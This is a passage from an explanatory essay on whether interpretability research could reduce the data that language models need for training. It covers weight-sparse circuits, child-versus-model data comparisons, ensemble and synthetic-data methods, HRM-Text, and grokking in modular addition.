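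Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a leading model researchers can explain. Segerie noted that sparse autoencoders captured about 65% of the variance in a model's activations, and that a model rebuilt from them would be very poor. The 65% also overstates how much researchers understand, since a feature can help reconstruct activations even if nobody knows what it does. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

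Researchers at OpenAI have tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

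They then wrote 20 simple tests in which the model had to choose between two continuations, and for each one removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the model's answers accurate. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end. The full circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

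The researchers could also predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

This is much closer to real understanding than a list of features, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call the sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed also raised its loss. A higher loss on the same amount of text means a data multiplier below 1. The researchers have struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each of the three circuits they studied by hand took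 about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Leo Gao, who led the work, defends the larger ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022, researchers studied how a small version of GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The circuit they found for this contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao says the sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The next goal could be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from 2018. Studying it would reveal recurring patterns that researchers could use to make an interpretable GPT-2 more efficiently.

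On this plan, the sparse models are for study, so the compute needed to train them matters less. OpenAI also hopes to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models instead of training inefficient sparse models from scratch. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small maps that convert between the two models' activations.

Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that Gao can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, because the model has absorbed so much detail about the world. Another thought the programme could still succeed within about ten years, particularly if AI does much of the work.

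The first commenter's objection is weaker than it appears when the goal is to save data, because researchers would need to understand only the general procedures, and the model could still learn facts from data. But nobody knows which procedures those are, or whether they are as simple as the circuit for quotation marks.

### Where the information comes from

Even if interpretability tools become good enough to read learned procedures out of any model, the model learned those procedures from training data that someone had to supply. Reading them out cannot add any information about the world that was not in that data.

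Information theory makes this precise. Let W stand for whatever a model needs to know about the world, D for the training text, and S for the structure that researchers read from a model trained on D. If S depends on W only through D, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. S can reveal no more about the world than D already does.

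A tenfold data saving can disappear if the count includes the data used to train the model that researchers studied. Suppose an ordinary model needs 10 trillion tokens. Researchers train one, study it and use what they learn to build a second model that performs equally well after only 1 trillion. The multiplier is 10 if only the second model's data is counted, but 10/11, or about 0.91, if all 11 trillion tokens are. If the second model's text was part of the first model's, the two used only 10 trillion different tokens, and the multiplier is 1. The researchers also had an equally good model before they trained the second.

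The picture changes if the same structure helps to train many later models:

| Later models | Ordinary training (trillion tokens) | First model plus later models (trillion tokens) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 90 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 9.9 |

These totals are right only if every model needs fresh data. That would be roughly true for a company that has to collect new recordings for each robot it designs, or pay experts for new judgements each time. It is not true of web text, because a thousand models can all train on the same 10 trillion tokens. Training a thousand copies of an existing model on less data would therefore not relieve a shortage of text.

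Reuse matters most when a new field has little data of its own. Suppose a language has only 1 billion tokens of written text, and an ordinary model would need 10 billion. Researchers take general procedures from a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of other languages, and with them the new model needs only the 1 billion that exist. Counted over the whole pipeline, this is very inefficient, because it uses more than 10 trillion tokens to replace 10 billion. But the 10 trillion were already available and nobody could have obtained the missing 9 billion, so the useful multiplier for the language's speakers is 10.

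Developers can already reuse what a large model has learned by continuing to train it on a new language. Interpretability would have to improve on this method, and it is more likely to do so where copying the weights is impractical, such as when the new model has a different architecture or works with a kind of data that the old one cannot process.

The inequality also allows a larger gain, because it limits what the text contains, not how much of it a model learns. Kim and colleagues' results show that ordinary training leaves much of it unlearned. Suppose that structure from the first model let a second one learn from the same 10 trillion tokens what an ordinary model would need 100 trillion to learn. The whole-pipeline count would still be 10 trillion different tokens, so the multiplier would be a real 10. But what researchers read from the weaker first model would have to help the second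 learn faster even the things that the first never learned.

People can also add information that was not in the training text. An expert does this by explaining why a proof fails, and a researcher does it by recognising a circuit as a known algorithm and replacing it with a better one. Neither contribution appears in a token count, so a fair comparison would also have to include the hours people spent.

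## How large the gap with humans is, and how far ordinary methods close it

Children are the best evidence that language can be learned from far less data than language models use. If models need more data because current training lacks something important, there may still be a way to train them on much less. Interpretability has less to add if ordinary methods can already close most of the gap, or if comparing models with children is unfair.

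### Counting what a child learns from

Developers train the largest open models on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or about 11 to 30 trillion words. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, so the models get 110,000 to 300,000 times as many. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) uses wider ranges of 10 to 100 million words for a young child and 1 to 10 trillion for a model, so the ratio could be anything from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

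Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to train AI on less data, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The company was raising money when it made this estimate, but dividing the word counts gives similar numbers.

A data efficiency multiplier compares the data needed for equal performance, which none of these ratios does. A frontier model's training text also covers law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, far more than any 12-year-old knows. A model would need less text if it only had to match the child, but it is hard to say how much less.

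The ratio also depends on what counts as data. The table below gives everything in bits, assuming about four bits per token of text.

| Source | Information (bits) | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 12 | 5 × 10⁸ | 300,000 times less |
| The whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 27,000 times less |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times more |

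The figure for the eyes is based on 2006 measurements of guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues, which imply that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The calculation adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see much the same scene, and assumes 200 million waking seconds. Yann LeCun assumed eight times as many bits per nerve fibre and estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much visual data as there is in 10 trillion tokens of text.

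By this count, the child has had more data than the model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might learn, objects to explaining the gap this way. He estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as everyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. If losing nearly all the bits makes so little difference, the number of bits cannot explain much of the gap. Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images, which a fair comparison would have to include.

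The objection doesn't settle whether some contact with the physical world makes words easier to learn. A blind child still handles a cup before hearing the word for it, while a model trained only on text can learn what a cup is only from other words.

Evolution gives the child a head start too. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte, and only some of them concern the brain. That is far too little to store a frontier corpus, but enough for a learning rule, a rough layout of the brain and drives such as hunger and curiosity. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of animal lives to find these, and a whole-pipeline count would include those lives. Still, whatever evolution contributed to human learning must have a fairly short description, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find one and give it to a machine.

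Earlier learning also matters. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, but only after 16 or more years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on such knowledge by removing familiar cues from a simple video game. For example, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main cues together, the time people took to finish the game rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. Removing cues about what objects were and how to use them made little difference to a machine-learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because the agent had started without that knowledge.

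Pretrained language models have a similar advantage when they learn from a prompt. They can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once.

### Whether a better algorithm is missing

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with the mileage of a self-driving car company. A fairer test would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of the much harder approach that Waymo and Tesla took. Byrnes concludes that the brain uses an undiscovered kind of algorithm, and guesses that human-level AI will need only something like "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training.

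The opposing view is that prior knowledge, model size and computation explain most of the gap, so no major ingredient is missing. On this view, self-driving cars need so much data partly because their networks have to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. A synapse is not equivalent to a parameter, but the difference in number is large enough to matter, since larger models need less data to reach a given loss.

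A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much size alone could save. With N for the number of parameters, the fuller version of the law is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If a developer divides computation well between parameters and data, the parameter and data terms end up about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could double without raising the loss, which would reduce the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/β). That factor is 6.6 with the data exponent β of 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, and 18 with the 0.24 that Kim and colleagues found. Small models trained on unusually large amounts of text could gain more. Increasing model size could therefore supply a tenfold saving, but that is far short of 100,000.

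Planning may also help close the gap. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to look ahead. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 times the human baseline, although it beat people on only 15 of the games. It did worst on games that require long exploration with few rewards, where human players can use what they already know about keys, doors and ladders.

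Byrnes doubts that simulated practice makes a system's learning comparable to a person's. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest in its own simulation, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as important for understanding how it learns. Byrnes agrees that the saving is useful to someone who has plenty of computation and little data.

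Interpretability has better prospects if human learning is less mysterious than Byrnes thinks and prior knowledge explains most of the gap. Trained networks would then contain much of what a new learner lacks, and interpretability could help extract it. If Byrnes is right, there is a very large saving to find, but today's networks may be the wrong place to look. Researchers can read from a network only what it has learned, and a language model may not have learned the brain's algorithm.

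Investors have put a lot of money into the search for new algorithms. The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes expects to need new loss functions and may replace gradient descent. In October 2026 the company raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It has no product yet. Its co-founder Asher Spector told Bloomberg that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The company is also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips to get more out of each one.

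Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. Both companies describe plans for new ways to train, and neither mentions studying the insides of trained networks. The funding shows how valuable a large data saving would be, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### Training models on what children hear

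Another way to study the gap is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words and lets them choose the network and training method. One design that did well, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Ordering the text from simple to difficult has helped little.

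Feng and colleagues trained models on what individual children heard at home, rather than on a mixture of sources like BabyLM's. The text came from transcripts of recordings made from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families, with children aged 6 months to 3 years. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, with 2.8 million in total. For each family, they trained small GPT-2 and GPT-BERT models from scratch, then trained other models on mixtures of families. They repeated every run with five random starts.

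The tests used only words that appeared somewhere in the transcripts. In the grammar test, a model had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the results were:

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Inheriting properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single family | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
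| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The test of inheriting properties checks whether a model understands that if all birds have some property, a new kind of bird has it too. Even with all the transcripts, the model scored close to chance on this test and on everyday knowledge of people, objects and places. The correlation between its judgments of word similarity and people's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, which is still very weak.

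More text clearly improved the models' grammar, but spreading the same amount of text over 20 families did not. Some families' speech was better training material than others', and the differences were related to the range and distribution of the words and to how caregivers and children took turns. The probabilities models gave to words also correlated with the ages at which children start to say them.

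Feng and colleagues compared the transcripts with up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4. Models trained on the invented conversations improved faster on meaning and world knowledge. These conversations may state more about the world than real ones, since a parent who says "put that over there" relies on the child to see what "that" is. But GPT-4 needed a vast amount of training text to be able to write them, so the pipeline as a whole does not save data.

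The transcripts cover only a small part of what the children heard, so these models do not show how a network would do on all of it. The models also received none of what the children saw or touched. The results fit the idea that a modest amount of speech is enough to start learning grammar, while much of the meaning comes from other sources. They give no evidence that an ordinary network trained on a child's transcripts can match the child.

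### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

The methods that Kim and colleagues tested need no knowledge of what happens inside a network. Their baseline was fairly strong, because they tuned the size of the model and the number of passes it made over its 200 million tokens. Beyond a point, larger models and more passes raised the loss. The lowest loss they got this way was about 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a model's weights and so discourages it from memorising its training text. The best value for their larger models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a multiplier of 2.09. Averaging the predictions of five such models gave the multiplier of 3.75, and the estimate of 5.17 assumes infinitely many infinitely large models.

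Averaging the outputs of several networks works better than putting all the parameters into one. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, and an ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that may explain this. According to the theory, when any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. If this holds for language, interpretability researchers could look for the features that a single model misses, and perhaps find a way to teach it all of them with less compute.

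Training the five models in the ensemble would take nearly 50 times the computation of the best ordinary model, which had 600 million parameters and made four passes over the text. This estimate uses the settings the researchers recommend for ensembles, with each model making 16 passes. Running five models also takes more computation than running one, but this is avoidable. The researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

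Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on the same problem. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, which is close to the amount a child takes in. In the unlimited track they can use almost as much computation as they like, and the lowest loss on new text wins. Q Labs finds the multiplier by checking how much text nanochat, an ordinary set of models, needs to reach the same loss. The multipliers below are interpolated from nanochat's curve of loss against amount of text.

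| Date in 2026 | Method | Loss | GPU-hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model of 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 19 March | Ensemble with 18 billion parameters in all | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | Larger ensemble, several design changes | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |
| June | 480 snapshots from five training runs | 2.987 | – | 12.9 |

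At $2 per GPU-hour, the March record cost about $1,400 and the April record about $4,400. Returns on extra computation fell quickly. The March entry used more than 100 times as much computation as the first entry and raised the multiplier by a factor of 2.6. The April entry used about three times as much computation as the March entry and raised the multiplier by about a fifth.

The June result comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a method that gets many models out of each training run. Every two passes over the text, the researchers lower the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) until the model settles, save a snapshot, and raise the rate again so that the model moves to a different solution. After a few rounds, each model also learns to match the predictions of the snapshot before it. The text gives only the token that came next, while the snapshot's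 predictions also indicate which other tokens would have been plausible. Finally, the researchers use about 132,000 held-out tokens to decide how much each snapshot counts in the average.

This method reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. Without the step in which each model learns from the previous snapshot, the loss was 3.028. The record used 960 passes. The improvement also appeared on three question-answering tests, where average accuracy matched what nanochat would reach with 16 times as much text.

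A multiplier of 12.9 is more than tenfold and was reached without any interpretability, but it depends on a weak baseline. The first entry, a single model that cost about $12 to train, scored 3.9, mainly because it was large and made several passes over the text, while the nanochat baseline makes one. Dividing 12.9 by 3.9 gives 3.3, close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that could repeat its text. The division is only approximate because the two multipliers apply at different losses. It suggests that the two projects found similar savings, and that both are still some way short of a tenfold gain over a well-tuned ordinary method.

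Nobody has shown that these gains hold at the scale of commercial models, and Q Labs calls this an open question. A developer can afford hundreds of passes over 100 million tokens, but the computation for that many passes over 10 trillion would cost more than any developer is likely to pay. The methods are more promising for specialised subjects and small languages, where there is so little text that a developer can afford much more computation per token.

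Another approach is to have a model write new text based on existing text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues searched a corpus for pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one from the other, and added its output to the training text. They tested this with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. On question-answering tests, the method's improvement over repeating the original documents was up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* goes further, combining synthetic material from the same source into one much longer document, a "megadoc". Such methods use computation for searching and writing as well as for training.

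### HRM-Text and the choice of training data

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most dramatic claim. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 40 billion unique tokens, did about as well on standard tests as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters trained on 4 to 36 trillion tokens. This comparison gives the figure of 100 to 900 times fewer tokens. Training took 46 hours on 16 GPUs and cost about $1,472.

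The model repeatedly applies two modules, a fast one that refines its current work and a slow one that keeps track of the overall context. The slow module updates once for every three updates of the fast one. The design is inspired by the brain, not by an analysis of trained networks. The model trains only on instructions paired with responses, never on ordinary running text. It can read the whole instruction at once, and it learns to predict only the response.

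The researchers assembled these pairs from public datasets. The largest source is FLAN, a collection of older language tests rewritten as instructions. It includes training questions from some of the tests in the comparison, such as BoolQ and DROP. Other datasets contain Wikipedia articles rewritten as exercises, school mathematics, textbook problems and questions taken from the web. Other AI models wrote many of the answers. For example, Nvidia produced the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2 with a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 40 billion tokens therefore include the output of models trained on far more data, and counting that data as well brings the total into the trillions.

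Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. They found a significant effect only on DROP, a reading test, and with only one of their two methods of searching for overlap. The model still scored 81.1% on DROP questions with no overlap. But this check does not account for the advantage the model got from practising on thousands of similar questions. Models trained mainly on web text get much less of that practice.

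Their own experiments indicate how much of the saving comes from the data. They also trained a standard transformer of the same size on the same pairs, with the same amount of computation. The table compares it with HRM-Text and with Llama 3.2, which has three times as many parameters.

| Model | Training tokens, with repeats | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
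|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, predicting all text | not listed | 48.4% | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Standard transformer, predicting responses only | 170 billion | 75.1% | 48.4% | 53.2% |
| HRM-Text | 60 billion | 84.5% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9 trillion | 77.7% | 48.0% | 58.0% |

In the second row, the transformer can also read the whole instruction at once, as HRM-Text does. Even without the new architecture, it nearly matches Llama on school mathematics and slightly beats it on the harder problems. The architecture adds 8 to 9 points on each of the three tests. That is a useful gain, but a standard network trained on carefully chosen questions and answers could already achieve most of the apparent hundredfold reduction in data.

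## How much data is saved when the structure of a task is known

The methods of Kim and colleagues and Q Labs let a model learn more from a fixed amount of text without giving it any information about what the text contains. Optimists expect interpretability to do better because they assume that learners use most of their data to find structure that someone could have given them. Small artificial tasks are the best place to test this assumption, since researchers know the structure exactly and can choose how much of it to reveal.

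### Ten features out of 10,000

Suppose a learner has to predict a number from 10,000 measurements. Each measurement is a blend of 10,000 underlying features, and the target is a weighted sum of only 10 of those features, with no noise.

With the measurements alone, the learner has to use ordinary regression. Because of the blending, the target depends on practically every measurement, so the learner has to estimate 10,000 unknown weights. Each example supplies one equation, so the learner needs about 10,000 examples.

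Now suppose we know the formula that turns measurements into features, and we know that only about 10 of the 10,000 features matter, but not which ones. There are roughly 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features from 10,000, but a good method can rule out a large share of them with each example, so the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. For k relevant features out of d, it needs about k·ln(d/k) examples, up to a constant factor. Here that is 10 × ln(1,000), or about 69.

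If the learner also knows which 10 features matter, it has 10 unknown weights and needs about 10 examples.

| What the learner knows | Examples needed | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the measurements | 10,000 | – |
| The list of features | about 69 | 145-fold |
| Which 10 features matter | 10 | 7-fold |

Most of the saving comes from having the right description of the input, even though that description contains no information about this particular target. This is encouraging for interpretability, because a good list of features might save a lot of data before anyone understands how a network uses them. Sparse autoencoders produce such lists, but they are sparse in a different sense. Only a few of their features are active on any one input, whereas the calculation above applies only to a target that depends on the same few features for every input.

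Researchers also have to find the description. The formula in this example is a table of 100 million numbers. Suppose they can work it out from a million inputs. Learning a single target then takes 1,000,069 examples in total, about 100 times as many as ordinary regression needs. If many targets depend on the same features, the total matches ordinary regression's at about 100 targets and falls to a tenth of it at about 1,100. The comparison is more favorable if finding the features takes only raw inputs, which may be easy to collect, while each target needs answers that people have to provide.

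A network may also find the relevant features without help. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on 400 examples whose inputs had 80,000 coordinates, only two of which determined the answer. The network fitted the examples by the fifth pass and began to do well on new inputs around the eightieth. The two relevant coordinates were 20 times larger than the rest, which made the task easier. Still, the network found the structure from far fewer examples than there were coordinates, although it needed more training time.

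The researchers then trained a tiny network with three hidden neurons and used what it had learned as the input layer of a larger one. They proved that, under certain conditions, the larger network gets almost every new input right after a single training step. Training the larger network this way used the same examples as training it from scratch, so it saved time but no data.

### How a network learns to add on a circle

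Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, which works like a clock. In the example from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and they used 30% of them, about 3,830. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it could not tell that 5 comes after 4. They worked out from its weights and activations that it had learned the following algorithm:

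1. The network places each number a on a circle by calculating cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles using the rules of trigonometry. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.
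4. It adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single value of k, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. A wrong answer that scores well for one value tends to score badly for others.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved its performance slightly. When they replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This nearly meets Gabriel Goh's strict standard for a readable version of a network.

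### Why the network memorises first

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on nearly all the others. It began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes over the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had developed gradually while test accuracy barely moved. Accuracy then rose suddenly when the network discarded what it had memorised.

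*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits. A memorising circuit forms quickly and stores the answers one by one, while a generalising circuit forms slowly and calculates them. The generalising circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it in the long run.

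Whether a network memorises or learns the algorithm depends on how much data there is. Memorising takes larger weights with every added example, while the weights the algorithm needs stay the same size. Below some critical dataset size, memorising takes smaller weights than the algorithm, so training does not favour a switch to the algorithm. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned the algorithm from the whole table and training them further on a small part of it. When that part was too small, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the dataset size at which this happened, as their theory predicted.

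They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. Some runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, and at least six were still at middling accuracy when training ended. As the dataset shrinks towards the critical size, training time rises faster than exponentially.

A network given the right algorithm in advance can still lose it if the training data and objective make memorising more efficient. Methods that only help the network find the algorithm sooner may not change the critical dataset size. To lower it, they would have to make the algorithm more efficient to represent or memorising less efficient.

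### How many examples different learners need

Theory gives some idea of how much data knowing the structure saves. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed two stages of training in *Why Do You Grok?*. At first, a network's weights stay close to their random starting values, and it behaves like a learner that has a fixed set of features and can only adjust how much each one counts. They proved that such a learner needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs, where p is the modulus, to get its squared error well below that of a trivial guess.

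This is because the network treats numbers as unrelated symbols, so renaming them all at random would not affect training. Features fixed before training would therefore have to work for every scrambled version of the addition table as well as the real one, and no fixed set can do that.

Later in training, the network changes its features to suit the data. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that about p^(5/3) pairs are then enough if the network separates right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin without large weights.

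Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, went further by building some of the structure into the network. In most networks, each neuron applies a function called a ReLU, whose graph is a bent line. Huang and Li replaced it with a sine wave, citing the circular algorithms found inside trained networks. They proved that a small sine network that fits its training examples needs only about p of them to generalize. Learners that treat the possible answers as interchangeable labels cannot do much better.

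| Learner | Pairs needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | For p = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | p² | 12,769 |
| Network that learns its own features | p^(5/3) | 2,600 |
| Small sine network | p | 113 |

The missing constants could change these numbers a lot. If the constants were equal, the sine network would have a multiplier of about 23 over a network that learns its own features. The multiplier would equal p^(2/3), so it would grow with the modulus p. In this task, the right structure slows the growth in the amount of data needed, which is worth more than a fixed percentage saving.

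The proof covers any small sine network that fits the data, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. Huang and Li therefore tested networks trained on different numbers of examples. Sine networks reached a given accuracy with fewer examples than otherwise identical ReLU networks. The same was true when they changed only the feed-forward part of a small transformer. They also trained networks on sums of up to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks remained almost perfectly accurate, while the ReLU networks' accuracy fell to chance.

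This is the clearest case so far of a finding about trained networks leading to a design that needs less data. However, a mathematician asked to design a network for clock arithmetic might well have suggested sine waves without looking inside a trained network.

### Fewer steps or fewer examples

Most other experiments that supply structure for modular addition keep the number of examples fixed and measure training time. Xu and colleagues trained a feed-forward network on a quarter of the addition table for modulus 113 and varied how they represented the numbers. With unrelated symbols, or with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each input) from one of OpenAI's text models, the network showed the usual long delay between learning the training pairs and learning the new pairs. When they encoded the numbers as sines and cosines, it learned both at the same time.

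The researchers trained a small network on the task, copied its embeddings into an eight-layer transformer, and trained the transformer on the same pairs. This gave a similar benefit without anyone needing to know that the embeddings contained sines and cosines. Including the small network's training, it took 74 seconds of computing instead of 393.

In a transformer, supplying the sines and cosines helped less. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) used 30% of the table and allowed up to 50,000 passes. Ordinary training generalised in 2 of 10 runs. Starting from sine and cosine embeddings raised this to 8 of 10, but those runs took 28,550 passes on average, and none succeeded without weight decay. A combination of general-purpose changes, including rescaling the network's activations to a fixed length, succeeded in all 10 runs after about 1,240 passes.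 Adding the sines and cosines to that combination reduced the average to 720 passes. With the same frequencies and a modulus of 59, however, the full method failed in every run.

Researchers can also train a network to respect a known property of the answers. In modular addition, for example, a + b always equals b + a. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, penalised networks for giving answers that broke this rule or the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). In one setting, this made networks generalise up to 100 times sooner. The networks trained on 80% of the addition table, so we can infer little from this result about how they would do with less data.

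The swapping rule lets a developer add the swapped version of every training pair without collecting new data. A training set that covers a random 30% of the table then grows to cover about 51%, or 1.7 times as many pairs.

The supplied structure also has to be the right kind. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) added a training term that pulls together the network's internal representations of chosen pairs. When the chosen pairs differed only in the order of their two numbers, all 15 runs generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner than with ordinary training. When the term grouped pairs by the rough size of their numbers, only 1 run in 15 generalised. That grouping is sensible and easy to learn, but it does not fit the circular features that the algorithm uses. Grouping by size did about as much harm as grouping at random.

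None of these training-time results gives a data efficiency multiplier. To find one, the researchers would have to repeat the runs with smaller and smaller parts of the table and record where each method stops working. A method that saves time may also save data when the training budget is limited, because small datasets take so long to learn from. But if ordinary training eventually succeeds on the same pairs, the structure was already in the data.

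Larger moduli give a more practical reason to encode numbers as angles. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) uses neural networks to attack a mathematical problem behind some modern encryption, with moduli of 2³⁵ and above. Learning a separate embedding for each of 34 billion integers would take an enormous amount of data. Earlier researchers had seen networks' embeddings move towards a circle during training, so *Salsa Fresca* puts the integers on a circle from the start. The encoding does not make every such problem easy. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) combines it with simplified training examples to train transformers to add long lists of numbers.

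### When the examples suffice but training does not

In sparse parity, a learner is given a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. Suppose there are 40 bits and three secret positions. There are 9,880 possible sets of positions, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. About 20 examples will almost always leave only the right set, and a computer can check them all in an instant. With 100 bits and 10 secret positions, about 50 examples are enough in principle, but a computer would have to search 17 trillion sets.

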